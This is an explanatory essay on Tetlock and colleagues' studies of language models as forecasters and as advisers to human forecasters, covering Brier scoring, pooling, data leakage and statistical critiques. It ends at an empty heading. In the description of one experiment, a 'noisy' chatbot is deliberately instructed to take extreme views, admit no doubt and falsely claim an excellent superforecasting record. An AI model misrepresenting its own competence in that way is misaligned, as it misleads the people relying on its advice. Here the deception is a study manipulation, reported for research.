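# Philip Tetlock's studies of language models as forecasters and as forecasting assistants

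## How are forecasts scored, and what was known before the 2024 studies?

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how well people predict political and economic events. In 2024 he co-authored two studies of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One study pooled the forecasts of twelve LLMs and compared the result with a human crowd's forecast. In the other, people could consult an LLM while making forecasts. Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics was the first author of both.

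Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing about matters as basic as how the cold war was going. He began collecting their predictions and waiting to see which came true. His resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that specialists did barely better than chance. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, however, described a small group of "superforecasters" with real and lasting skill. Their records came from forecasting tournaments, in which people predict future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters.

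### The Brier score

A binary forecasting question asks whether a particular event will happen by a particular date, and a forecaster answers with a probability. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, give the example of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. To count as a liftoff, the rocket had to leave the pad intact and under its own power. It did so on 20 April, so the question resolved "yes".

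The usual way to score the answer is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose three people forecast an event at 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.7² = 0.49, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25, so that is the natural baseline for a forecaster with no information. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If the event had not happened, the 90% forecast would have scored 0.81.

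Because the error is squared, forecasters also do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *f* = *p*. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%.

The second term in that formula, *p*(1 − *p*), is luck that no forecaster can remove, and it depends entirely on the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that someone who knows the exact odds will still average 0.25 on coin tosses, but only 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. So a Brier score means little apart from its question set. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, scored 0.07 on one set of questions in 2023 and 0.19 on the set that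 Schoenegger and Tetlock's team used a few months later, but this doesn't mean the crowd got worse. Comparisons are safe only between forecasters who answered the same questions, preferably on the same day.

A second measure, calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is desirable, but a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who is more likely to be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners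 won when the forecast implied one in ten, but has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

### Why pooling helps, and when it doesn't

The three forecasters above had an average score of (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.22. If they had averaged their forecasts, the combined forecast would have been 60%, with a score of 0.16. That is 0.06 better than their average score, without any new information.

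The 0.06 is no accident. It equals the variance of the three forecasts, which is the average squared distance from their mean: (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.06. In general,

average individual score = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the outcome. It is also the simplest explanation of the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of a pooled forecast to be more accurate than most of the forecasts in it. When people err in different directions, their errors partly cancel.

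Pooling forecasts does not cancel an error that everyone shares. Suppose all three forecasters overlook the same piece of news, so that their forecasts drop by 20 points to 70%, 40% and 10%. The pooled forecast also drops by 20 points. Their average score worsens to 0.42 and the pool's score to 0.36, so the gain from pooling is still 0.06. If the three also rely on the same source, their forecasts move closer together and the gain shrinks. This problem arises in both 2024 studies. LLMs learn from overlapping text, and people who consult the same chatbot may end up with the same forecast, a risk that Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) set out to test in *AI-Augmented Predictions*.

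Both studies pool forecasts by taking the median, the middle forecast, and the identity is not exact for the median. The median ignores how far out the extreme forecasts lie, which usually limits the effect of wild answers. But suppose three forecasters give 90%, 80% and 10% for an event that does not happen. The mean, 60%, scores 0.36, which is better than the average individual score of 0.49. The median, 80%, scores 0.64, which is worse than that average, whereas a mean never scores worse than it. Still, the median has a good record in practice, and Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, cite a large literature in which it is a surprisingly strong way to combine forecasts.

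### Which humans?

A claim that an AI forecasts "as well as people" depends heavily on which people, and three standards are easy to confuse.

The lowest standard is the ordinary paid participant. For *ForecastBench*, which Tetlock co-wrote, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each spent about an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200, and the median of their forecasts scored 0.121. They also tested the highest standard, a group of 39 superforecasters, whose median forecast scored 0.096 on the same set. Talent probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the superforecasters had nine days and, from about halfway through, could read and discuss one another's reasoning. Both scores are for pooled forecasts, so a single member of either group would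 usually have done worse.

The third standard is the crowd on a public platform such as Metaculus. Anyone can sign up. People pick the questions they care about, revise their forecasts as news arrives, and on many questions can see the current crowd forecast before giving their own. The pooled forecast is hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus in which the pool of all forecasters outperformed pools of the best 5, 10 and so on up to 30. Most people in a tournament answer only some of the questions, so the total number of participants can overstate how many people forecast each question.

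*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* compares LLMs with a crowd of human forecasters on a forecasting platform. *AI-Augmented Predictions* studies Prolific participants, who received $5 and could earn another $100 for accuracy. Neither paper tests an LLM against superforecasters.

Even on a single platform, how well an AI system appears to forecast can depend on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of recent evidence, reports that one AI system came 23rd among 539 people in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, which puts it in the top 5%. It also came 23rd among the 42 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is slightly below the middle.

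In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford gives the scores for October of that year, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is omniscience: 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for LLMs with no special tuning. The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions from the AI forecasts, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

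### Forecasting with machines before 2024

People and computers were forecasting together before LLMs were useful for forecasting. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a tournament for human crowds called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Its next programme aimed to combine human reasoning with machine-driven systems, according to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) dates the grant for one of the competing systems, SAGE, to 2017.

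Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, report how SAGE performed. From April to November 2019, 1,085 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online work, forecast 398 questions. About half used a separate control platform with no machine help. The SAGE team randomly assigned the rest to one of three displays: historical data alone, data plus a statistical model's forecast, or data plus models that the user could adjust. The models were conventional ones that extrapolate a series of numbers from its past values, and they covered only 177 of the questions. SAGE also blended machine forecasts into the final pool, where a single machine forecast could carry as much weight as eight people of average skill.

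SAGE's best entry scored 0.3065, about 10% better than the best human-only entry, which scored 0.3398. (The competition used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, with up to five possible answers per question, so these scores are not comparable with the others in this section.) It is less clear how much of the gain came from the models. The team attributed about 97% of the advantage to additional forecasts from SAGE's own users and better ways of combining human forecasts. Some of those users had seen the models' forecasts, and as a group they were about 6% more accurate than those who had not. But no single stage produced a statistically significant gain, and seeing the models' forecasts improved accuracy only for skilled forecasters, not for the average user.

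LLMs let machines attempt questions about events such as coups and strikes, for which no tidy series of past numbers exists. In the first serious test, described in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 participants. They told the model to reason like a superforecaster, gave it each question's background text, and recorded the crowd's median at the end of the same day. On the 23 binary questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20, much worse than the crowd's 0.07, and the crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of them.

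GPT-4's average score of 0.20 was also not significantly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn (p = 0.23). With only 23 questions of very uneven difficulty, the uncertainty on GPT-4's average was around 0.04 either way, too much to tell whether it was really better. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the human crowd despite the small sample (p = 0.003). Schoenegger and Park noted that their design may have been unfair because it compared one model with the pooled judgment of many people. They suggested testing a larger ensemble of varied LLMs, and also people who forecast with an LLM's help. The two 2024 studies tested these ideas.

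Halawi and colleagues built a system around GPT-4. It searches news archives, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on successful forecasts then make three predictions each, and the system combines all six. On 914 test questions from five platforms, the system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the platforms' crowds and 0.208 for the best model without the system. Most of the improvement came from the news. The system scored 0.206 with neither retrieval nor the extra training, and 0.186 with retrieval but not the extra training. A weighted average of the system and the crowd, with the crowd counting four times as much, scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

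### Why the events had to lie in the future

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on questions that had already resolved, giving it only news from before a simulated date. This method, called backtesting, is faster than waiting for events to unfold, but it is risky because the model's training data may already contain the answers.

A model can absorb a question's outcome even if the question itself never appears in its training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that an event that settles a question also produces news stories, and a model trained on those stories absorbs the outcome. Even a little leaked information is enough to distort the score. If it moves a forecast from 60% to 80% on an event that happened, the error halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the Brier score falls by three-quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

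To avoid this, Halawi and colleagues tested their models only on questions published after the models' training data ended. That deals with the most obvious leak, but Paleka and colleagues found others. Search engines return pages whose stated dates are wrong. The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a set contains only questions resolved by January 2024, a question asking whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be in it only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had this flaw, though Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it changed the result.

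Asking about future events removes all of these problems, because nobody, including the experimenters, knows the answers yet. Both 2024 studies did this, as Schoenegger and Park had done earlier. A model with internet access might still look up human forecasters' current predictions and repeat them.

The tournament behind *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) ran on Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. That paper and *AI-augmented predictions* (2025) both appeared as preprints in February 2024, the same month as Halawi and colleagues' system. *Science Advances* accepted *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* on 7 October and published it in November. *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* published *AI-augmented predictions* in 2025. Both papers used LLMs from late 2023, mainly GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

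## Can a crowd of language models forecast as well as a crowd of people?

For *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues put together a crowd of twelve LLMs from companies in six countries. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to an estimated 1.6 trillion. The crowd included GPT-4 both with and without Bing web search, and Google's PaLM 2 both on its own and inside the Bard chatbot, so it was less varied than twelve unrelated models would have been. Nine of the twelve had no internet access.

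The 31 yes-or-no questions came from the Metaculus tournament. They included whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024, whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000, and whether at least four of nine large European cities would have a white Christmas. Forecasters on the site, including one of the paper's authors, wrote the questions, and Metaculus staff reviewed them.

The team put each question to each model three times within 48 hours of the question opening. They prompted the model to act as a superforecaster, consider how often similar events had happened, reason step by step and give a probability. The prompt also contained the tournament's background text and rules for settling the question, so even a model without internet access got some recent information. Twelve models answering 31 questions three times each would have produced 1,116 forecasts, but the team got 1,007 because some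 models had technical failures, others declined certain questions, and the team dropped Bard in December when Google began replacing the model behind it.

The LLM crowd's forecast on a question was the median of all the forecasts the models gave, up to 36. The team compared it with the Metaculus median at the end of the day the models answered, or at the end of the question's second day if they answered on the first. Matching the dates was fair, but it meant recording the human crowd's forecast early. The tournament drew 925 people in all, and presumably far fewer had answered any one question by its second day. On 15 of the 31 questions, the human forecasters could not yet see the crowd's forecast when the team recorded it.

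### What pooling added

The LLM crowd scored 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50% (p = 0.026, or 0.039 after a correction for testing three hypotheses). The human crowd scored 0.19, and the difference between the two crowds was not significant (p = 0.85). The table also gives each model's score and its calibration index, explained below.

| Forecaster | Internet access | Brier score | Calibration index |
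|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | Yes | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | Yes | 0.19 | 0.071 |
| Falcon-180B | No | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | No | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | No | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | No | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | No | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-70B | No | 0.25 | 0.071 |
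| Coral (Command) | Yes | 0.38 | 0.212 |
| LLM crowd | Mixed | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Human crowd | Yes | 0.19 | – |

Only three models beat the pooled median, which is the usual pattern in human crowds too. On any single yes-or-no question, the median forecast cannot be more accurate than about half of its members, because those on one side of it are closer to the truth. It can beat most of them only over many questions, if different members are wrong on different questions. Suppose three models give 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens, then rotate those forecasts over the next two questions, which also resolve "yes". Each model's Brier score averages 0.22, while the median is 60% every time and scores 0.16.

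In the study, the twelve models' individual scores average about 0.23, so pooling improved on a typical member by roughly 0.03. A good part of that improvement came from limiting the effect of Coral's poor forecasts. The other eleven models average 0.21, only slightly worse than the pool.

It is tempting to conclude that pooling closed the gap between LLMs and people, and I think the numbers don't support this.

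The LLM crowd scored 0.20, the same as GPT-4 alone in the earlier tournament, but the human score went from 0.07 to 0.19 on a different set of questions. On the new set, GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, further below 0.25 than the LLM crowd. Nobody choosing a model in October 2023 had these results, but GPT-4 would have been an obvious choice.

GPT-4's lead may be luck. When the team compared every pair of forecasters and corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences involved Coral. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence on whether internet access helps. GPT-4 did no better with Bing than without it, and Coral came last despite having internet access. Halawi and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their improvement from news retrieval, but they used a system built for the purpose. The three connected models in the silicon crowd were given a single fixed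 prompt and chose their own searches. In 2024 FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, tried that prompt in ChatGPT with a question about whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year. The model did not check whether they had already done so.

### The lean towards "yes"

The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this with acquiescence bias, the tendency of people answering questionnaires to agree regardless of the question.

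Their test of whether the average forecast is above 50% seems to contain a mistake. Both the preprint and the journal version report a t statistic of 86.20, but the published mean and standard deviation give about 11 for a test against 50% and about 87 for a test against zero. A t of 11 would still be overwhelming evidence if the 1,007 forecasts were independent, but they concern only 31 questions.

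Good forecasts should average close to the share of events that happen, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. If each of the 31 events had a 57% chance, there would be about a one in eight chance that 14 or fewer would happen. A lean toward yes is therefore plausible, but this set of questions is too small to establish it. The team also didn't ask any question in reverse, such as whether Hamas would *keep* control of Gaza. Doing so would have separated a habit of agreeing from a mistaken view of events.

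If the models do lean toward "yes", the lean would hurt their accuracy more on question sets where most answers are "no". Metaculus reports that about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve "no", and in the prompt for its own test bots it now tells the models to give extra weight to the status quo.

The calibration index in the table measures a related problem. To calculate it, the team sorted forecasts into bins of similar probability, measured the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaged the squared gaps. The LLM crowd's 0.041 corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points, and GPT-4's 0.075 to about 27. Schoenegger and colleagues call the models poorly calibrated and the LLM crowd overconfident, meaning that its probabilities were too high. Again, 31 questions are too few to measure calibration precisely. In a bin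 of six events that each have a 50% chance, the share that happen will typically differ from 50% by about 20 points through luck alone.

Schoenegger and colleagues found that the LLM crowd's pooled forecasts were too high, though they still beat the 50% baseline. In the preprint, they suggest that taking the median counteracted the models' tendency to forecast too high. That seems too strong, since pooling cannot cancel an error that most members share.

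### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.85 means that if the two crowds were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 85% of the time. It is not the probability that the crowds are equally accurate. A small study will usually fail to find a significant difference unless the true difference is large.

A confidence interval is more informative. The scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.12 for the LLM crowd and 0.19 for the human crowd, which gives a standard error for the difference of

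√(0.12²/31 + 0.19²/31) ≈ 0.04

The LLM crowd was worse by a little under 0.01, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.07 to +0.09. The data are therefore compatible with the LLM crowd being much better or much worse than the human crowd. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 500 questions with the same spread of scores.

The team could probably have compared the two crowds somewhat more precisely with the questions it had. It treated their scores as unrelated samples in its test, although both crowds answered the same questions. Comparing the scores question by question would remove the variation that comes from some questions being harder for everyone.

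To argue that the crowds were equivalent, Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test, in which researchers must show that any difference is smaller than a margin they choose. They set theirs at half a standard deviation, a conventional "medium" effect in psychology, which came to 0.081 on the Brier scale. The test ruled out larger differences in both directions (p = 0.017 and p = 0.040).

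FutureSearch objected in September 2024 that this margin is far too wide. The human crowd scored 0.19, so any score up to 0.271 falls within the margin, including the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The difference between pooled superforecasters (0.146) and the pool of all participants (0.195) on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, would also fall within it. FutureSearch disclosed its commercial interest in the question. Much of its work would be obsolete if simple prompts to an LLM could forecast at a superhuman level.

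The objection is right about the margin, though it slightly misdescribes the test. To pass, a forecaster must have an average score inside the margin, and the data must also make a difference outside it unlikely. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.06 worse than the human crowd, which is too close to the margin of 0.081 to pass with only 31 questions. With the same results over several hundred questions, that person would pass, and a test that can count an uninformative forecaster as equivalent to the Metaculus crowd is not much use.

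Schoenegger and colleagues concede much of this. They label the test as not preregistered and write that the bounds are wide, so they cannot show that the difference is close to zero. They also thank two readers in the preprint for finding a coding error in an earlier version of the test. The abstract's phrase "statistically indistinguishable" is accurate, but the title's claim that LLM crowds "rival human crowd accuracy" is harder to defend on 31 questions.

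### Showing the models the human forecast

The paper's second study used only GPT-4 and Claude 2, on the same 31 questions. The team waited until Metaculus had revealed the human crowd's forecast, then asked each model for a range of probabilities, using a longer prompt based on Tetlock and Gardner's "ten commandments" of superforecasting. Next, the team told the model the human median and invited it to revise its forecast, warning it against both ignoring the crowd and relying on the crowd too much. The team scored the midpoint of each range.

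Both models improved, GPT-4 from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. They seemed to update sensibly, changing their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd (correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2) and narrowing their ranges when the human median fell inside them.

In an exploratory analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues found that simply averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did better than the model's own revision. The average scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.011 and 0.001), but the p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the test counted three runs on the same question as three separate observations. When the models reasoned about how far to trust the crowd, their forecasts came out slightly worse than if they had always moved halfway to the human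 median, as averaging does.

The preprint does not give the human median's own score at this later date, when the median was more accurate than in the main study. Without that score, readers can't tell whether the models added anything to the human forecast or only benefited from it. Halawi and colleagues did make that comparison, and their best blend improved on the crowd's score by only 0.003.

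### Do newer and larger pools do better?

The preprint proposed a much larger set of models as the natural next step. Later results suggest that the number of models matters less than which models are included and how their forecasts are combined.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The models ranged from small ones run on a local machine to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could search the internet. Many of the questions had resolved before some of the models finished training, so the fair test is the 94 questions that resolved after every model had finished. On those, the median of the models' forecasts scored 0.343 and the mean scored 0.313, both worse than answering 50% to every question.

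The ten cloud models, all newer than the silicon crowd, scored almost the same without the small local models (0.343 and 0.312), so the local models, some about as old as the silicon crowd, were not the main reason for the poor scores. But the task was harder than the silicon crowd's in some ways. Douven gave the models a one-sentence statement and a date, without the background text that came with the Metaculus questions, and told them to think briefly. The questions also differed, so the scores cannot be compared directly. Still, pooling forecasts does not guarantee a result better than no forecast at all.

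Douven got better results by using 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each model. A logistic regression, which combines the models' forecasts in a weighted sum, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of those nine lowered the combined forecast. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from those of the other models, and hardly favoured the more accurate models.

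This is good evidence that different errors are useful, but most of the gain could have been achieved without the models. The regression scored 0.241 to the mean's 0.313, an improvement of 0.072, and saying 50% every time would have given an improvement of 0.063. The regression did more than move forecasts toward 50%, though. Given a random pair of statements, one true and one false, it rated the true one higher 63% of the time, while the mean did no better than chance.

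Douven also found that the models' mean forecast had about twice the Brier score of the Manifold market, even with market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training ended. Douven reconciles this with the silicon crowd's result by arguing that a market is harder to beat than a set of simultaneous tournament forecasts, because its traders bet repeatedly and react to one another. That is probably part of the explanation, but it overstates the contrast, because Metaculus forecasters can also revise their forecasts, and on about half of the 31 questions they could already see the crowd's view.

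The clearest evidence on how the size of a pool affects its accuracy comes from Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots, most of which can search for news. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that a team of the two best bots beat the best bot alone, that teams of up to about ten performed similarly well, and that larger teams did worse. It ranked the bots on one set of questions and tested the teams on another, so luck on the test questions could not affect the ranking. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, as in the silicon crowd.

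Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that teams of 30 or more bots again did worse than the ten best. Against a team of professional forecasters, the top ten scored −0.26 and all 274 bots together scored −12.08, where zero means a tie. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −12 means giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

A simple model shows why the benefit runs out so early. Suppose *N* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

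ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*

As *N* grows, this falls towards a limit of ρ, the part of the error that everyone shares. Ten forecasters achieve 90% of the possible reduction, whatever the value of ρ, and twelve achieve 92%. Each member after the tenth can therefore add very little, even if it is as good as the rest. In the Metaculus tournaments, the additional bots were worse than the rest, because larger teams added bots from further down the leaderboard. A team of 30 equally good bots might do no worse than a team of ten, but the tournaments did not test one.

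## Do people forecast better with a language model to consult?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* gave people an LLM to talk to while they forecast, whereas in the second part of the silicon crowd study, LLMs revised their own forecasts after seeing a human one. On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people through Prolific and asked them six questions with numerical answers, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December.

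The team randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots, which looked alike on screen. The superforecasting assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, told to start from the base rate (how often similar things had happened), adjust for the case at hand and give a number with an uncertainty range. The noisy assistant was the same model, told to ignore base rates, take an extreme view, admit no doubt and present itself as a superforecaster with an excellent record. The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model, told not to give forecasts at all.

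Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message and could then use it as much or as little as they liked. GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so participants could not get that week's exchange rate from it. The team dropped 161 people who failed an attention check or never engaged with the chatbot, leaving 991. The preregistered plan called for these exclusions, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, for instance if more people ignored one chatbot than another.

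### How the team measured error

Errors in dollars, refugees and flights can't be averaged directly, so the team converted them to a common scale. It took the absolute difference between each forecast and the true value, and trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end. It then divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question and capped the resulting scores at three standard deviations. The paper describes the trimming as removing values, but a later analysis uses 5,946 scores, one for each of 991 participants on each of six questions. The team must therefore have replaced extreme errors with a cut-off value rather than removing them.

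Suppose the dollar ends the year at 90 roubles and the control group's errors have a standard deviation of 20. Someone who forecast 100 roubles is off by 10 and scores 0.5. Someone who forecast 1,000 would score 45.5, but trimming limits that score to at most 3.

The trimming rule matters a great deal because people could enter any number. The preregistered plan was to trim only the control group, but a few extreme answers then dominated the averages, which differed between groups by up to a thousandfold on some questions. The team therefore trimmed all three groups. Schoenegger and colleagues disclosed this change in the published paper, but in the first version, released in February 2024, they described the trimming as preregistered. The results are similar in both. The averages in the first version give error reductions of 23% and 27% for the two assistants, compared with 24% and 28% in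 the final one.

### The main result, question by question

In the final version, the average error was 0.89 for the control group, 0.68 for people with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 for people with the noisy one. Both assisted groups did significantly better than the control group (p < 0.001), and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.39).

The team also gave each assistant just the questions and recorded its own answers. The last two columns of the table show how far those answers were from the truth.

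| Question | Control group | Superforecasting group | Noisy group | Superforecasting assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
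| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

The noisy assistant's own forecasts were worse than the superforecasting assistant's on all six questions, but its users did better than the other assistant's users on three: the Dow Jones average, the hash rate and the flights.

The published interval for the superforecasting group's advantage over the control group is 0.14 to 0.28. It accounts for chance differences in who ended up in each group, but treats the six questions as fixed. If the questions are treated as a sample of those the team might have asked, the interval is much wider, roughly 0.02 to 0.40. For the noisy assistant it is roughly −0.02 to 0.51, which just includes zero benefit. Narrowing these wider intervals would require more questions, since recruiting more people would have little effect.

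### The hash rate question

Bitcoin's hash rate is the number of guesses per second that the computers on its network make as they compete to add the next batch of transactions. Forecasters had to give the figure in terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second. The answer was in the hundreds of millions, which few people outside the industry would have known even roughly.

The noisy group's median answer was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups'. Some participants seem to have forecast bitcoin's price, then a little under $40,000, instead of its hash rate. The noisy assistant's users were at most half as likely as participants in the other groups to give an answer that could have been a price. Some participants may also have confused the units. People often quote hash rates in exahashes, and an exahash is a million terahashes, so anyone who copied "250" without converting it would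 have given far too low an answer. Schoenegger and colleagues remain unsure what happened.

Absolute error is nearly the same for all answers that are far too low. If the truth is 500 million, then 40,000 and 40 both miss by almost 500 million, while 800 million misses by only 300 million. The noisy group therefore gained a lot just by giving bigger numbers. Oddly, the superforecasting group did not gain too, even though its assistant's own answer was only 49% too low. Most of its users evidently didn't ask for that number, didn't trust it or didn't enter it correctly.

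Without this question, the average errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 for the superforecasting group and 0.47 for the noisy group. The reductions relative to the control group become about 41% and 29%, and the superforecasting assistant is significantly better than the noisy one (p = 0.024). There is a decent case for the exclusion, since an answer of 40,000 probably reflects a misread question rather than a judgment about bitcoin mining. But the analysis was exploratory. The team chose it after seeing the data, and its results match the order that the two prompts were designed to produce.

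Dropping the Dow Jones question instead would also change the ranking of the assistants, leaving them tied at 0.69. The advantage over the control group depends much less on any one question, since dropping any of them leaves both assisted groups' errors at least 18% below the control group's.

### Fewer wild answers, or better judgment?

The medians may explain how an assistant built to give bad advice could still help people. For each group, the team took the median on each question and averaged these medians across questions.

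| Measure | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error, without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median error, without the hash rate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Excluding the hash rate question, the noisy group had a lower average error than the control group but nearly twice its median error. This could happen if the noisy assistant helped some people avoid absurd answers but made typical forecasts less accurate.

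The flights question fits this explanation. The control group's average error there was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 1.00, which would fit about 13% of people scoring close to the cap of 3 and everyone else scoring close to zero. The noisy group averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so hardly anyone can have been far off. An assistant's estimate that is 46% too high still helps a person who doesn't know whether the world has ten thousand flights a day or ten million. Plots in the paper also support this explanation, since most of the noisy group's advantage came from fewer forecasts at the trimming limit.

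Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that people deliberate more when they discuss numbers and uncertainty with a capable model. That may also have happened, but *AI-Augmented Predictions* can't separate the two explanations. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain. The distinction matters for people who already know roughly how big the answer is, because they have little to gain from a sense of scale and bad advice could easily make their forecasts worse.

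### Do assistants spoil the pool?

The team also used the medians to test whether sharing an LLM makes people's pooled forecasts worse. The results were mixed. With all six questions, the noisy group had the best pooled score and the superforecasting group was no different from the control. Without the hash rate question, the noisy group was clearly the worst, and the superforecasting group's small advantage over the control was not significant.

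However, the test may not quite measure pooling, because the paper refers first to median forecasts and then to medians of the dependent variable, which is the error. If half a group is 10 too high and half is 10 too low, the median error is 10, but the pooled forecast may be almost perfect. A direct test would compare how widely forecasts spread in each group, and how much more accurate each group's pooled forecast was than its typical member's.

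In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the same problem outside the laboratory. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with noise. That reads too much into the correlation, because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who pick unrelated probabilities scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors correlated at about 0.86.

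Spiro then checked whether Metaculus's human crowd had drifted towards the LLMs' views on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd had moved in their direction, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used the crowd's first forecast after 1 February 2023 as the "after" measure, when few people can have been forecasting with an LLM and the three models in the study did not yet exist, so it provides little evidence about what happens once such use is routine.

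### Skill and difficulty

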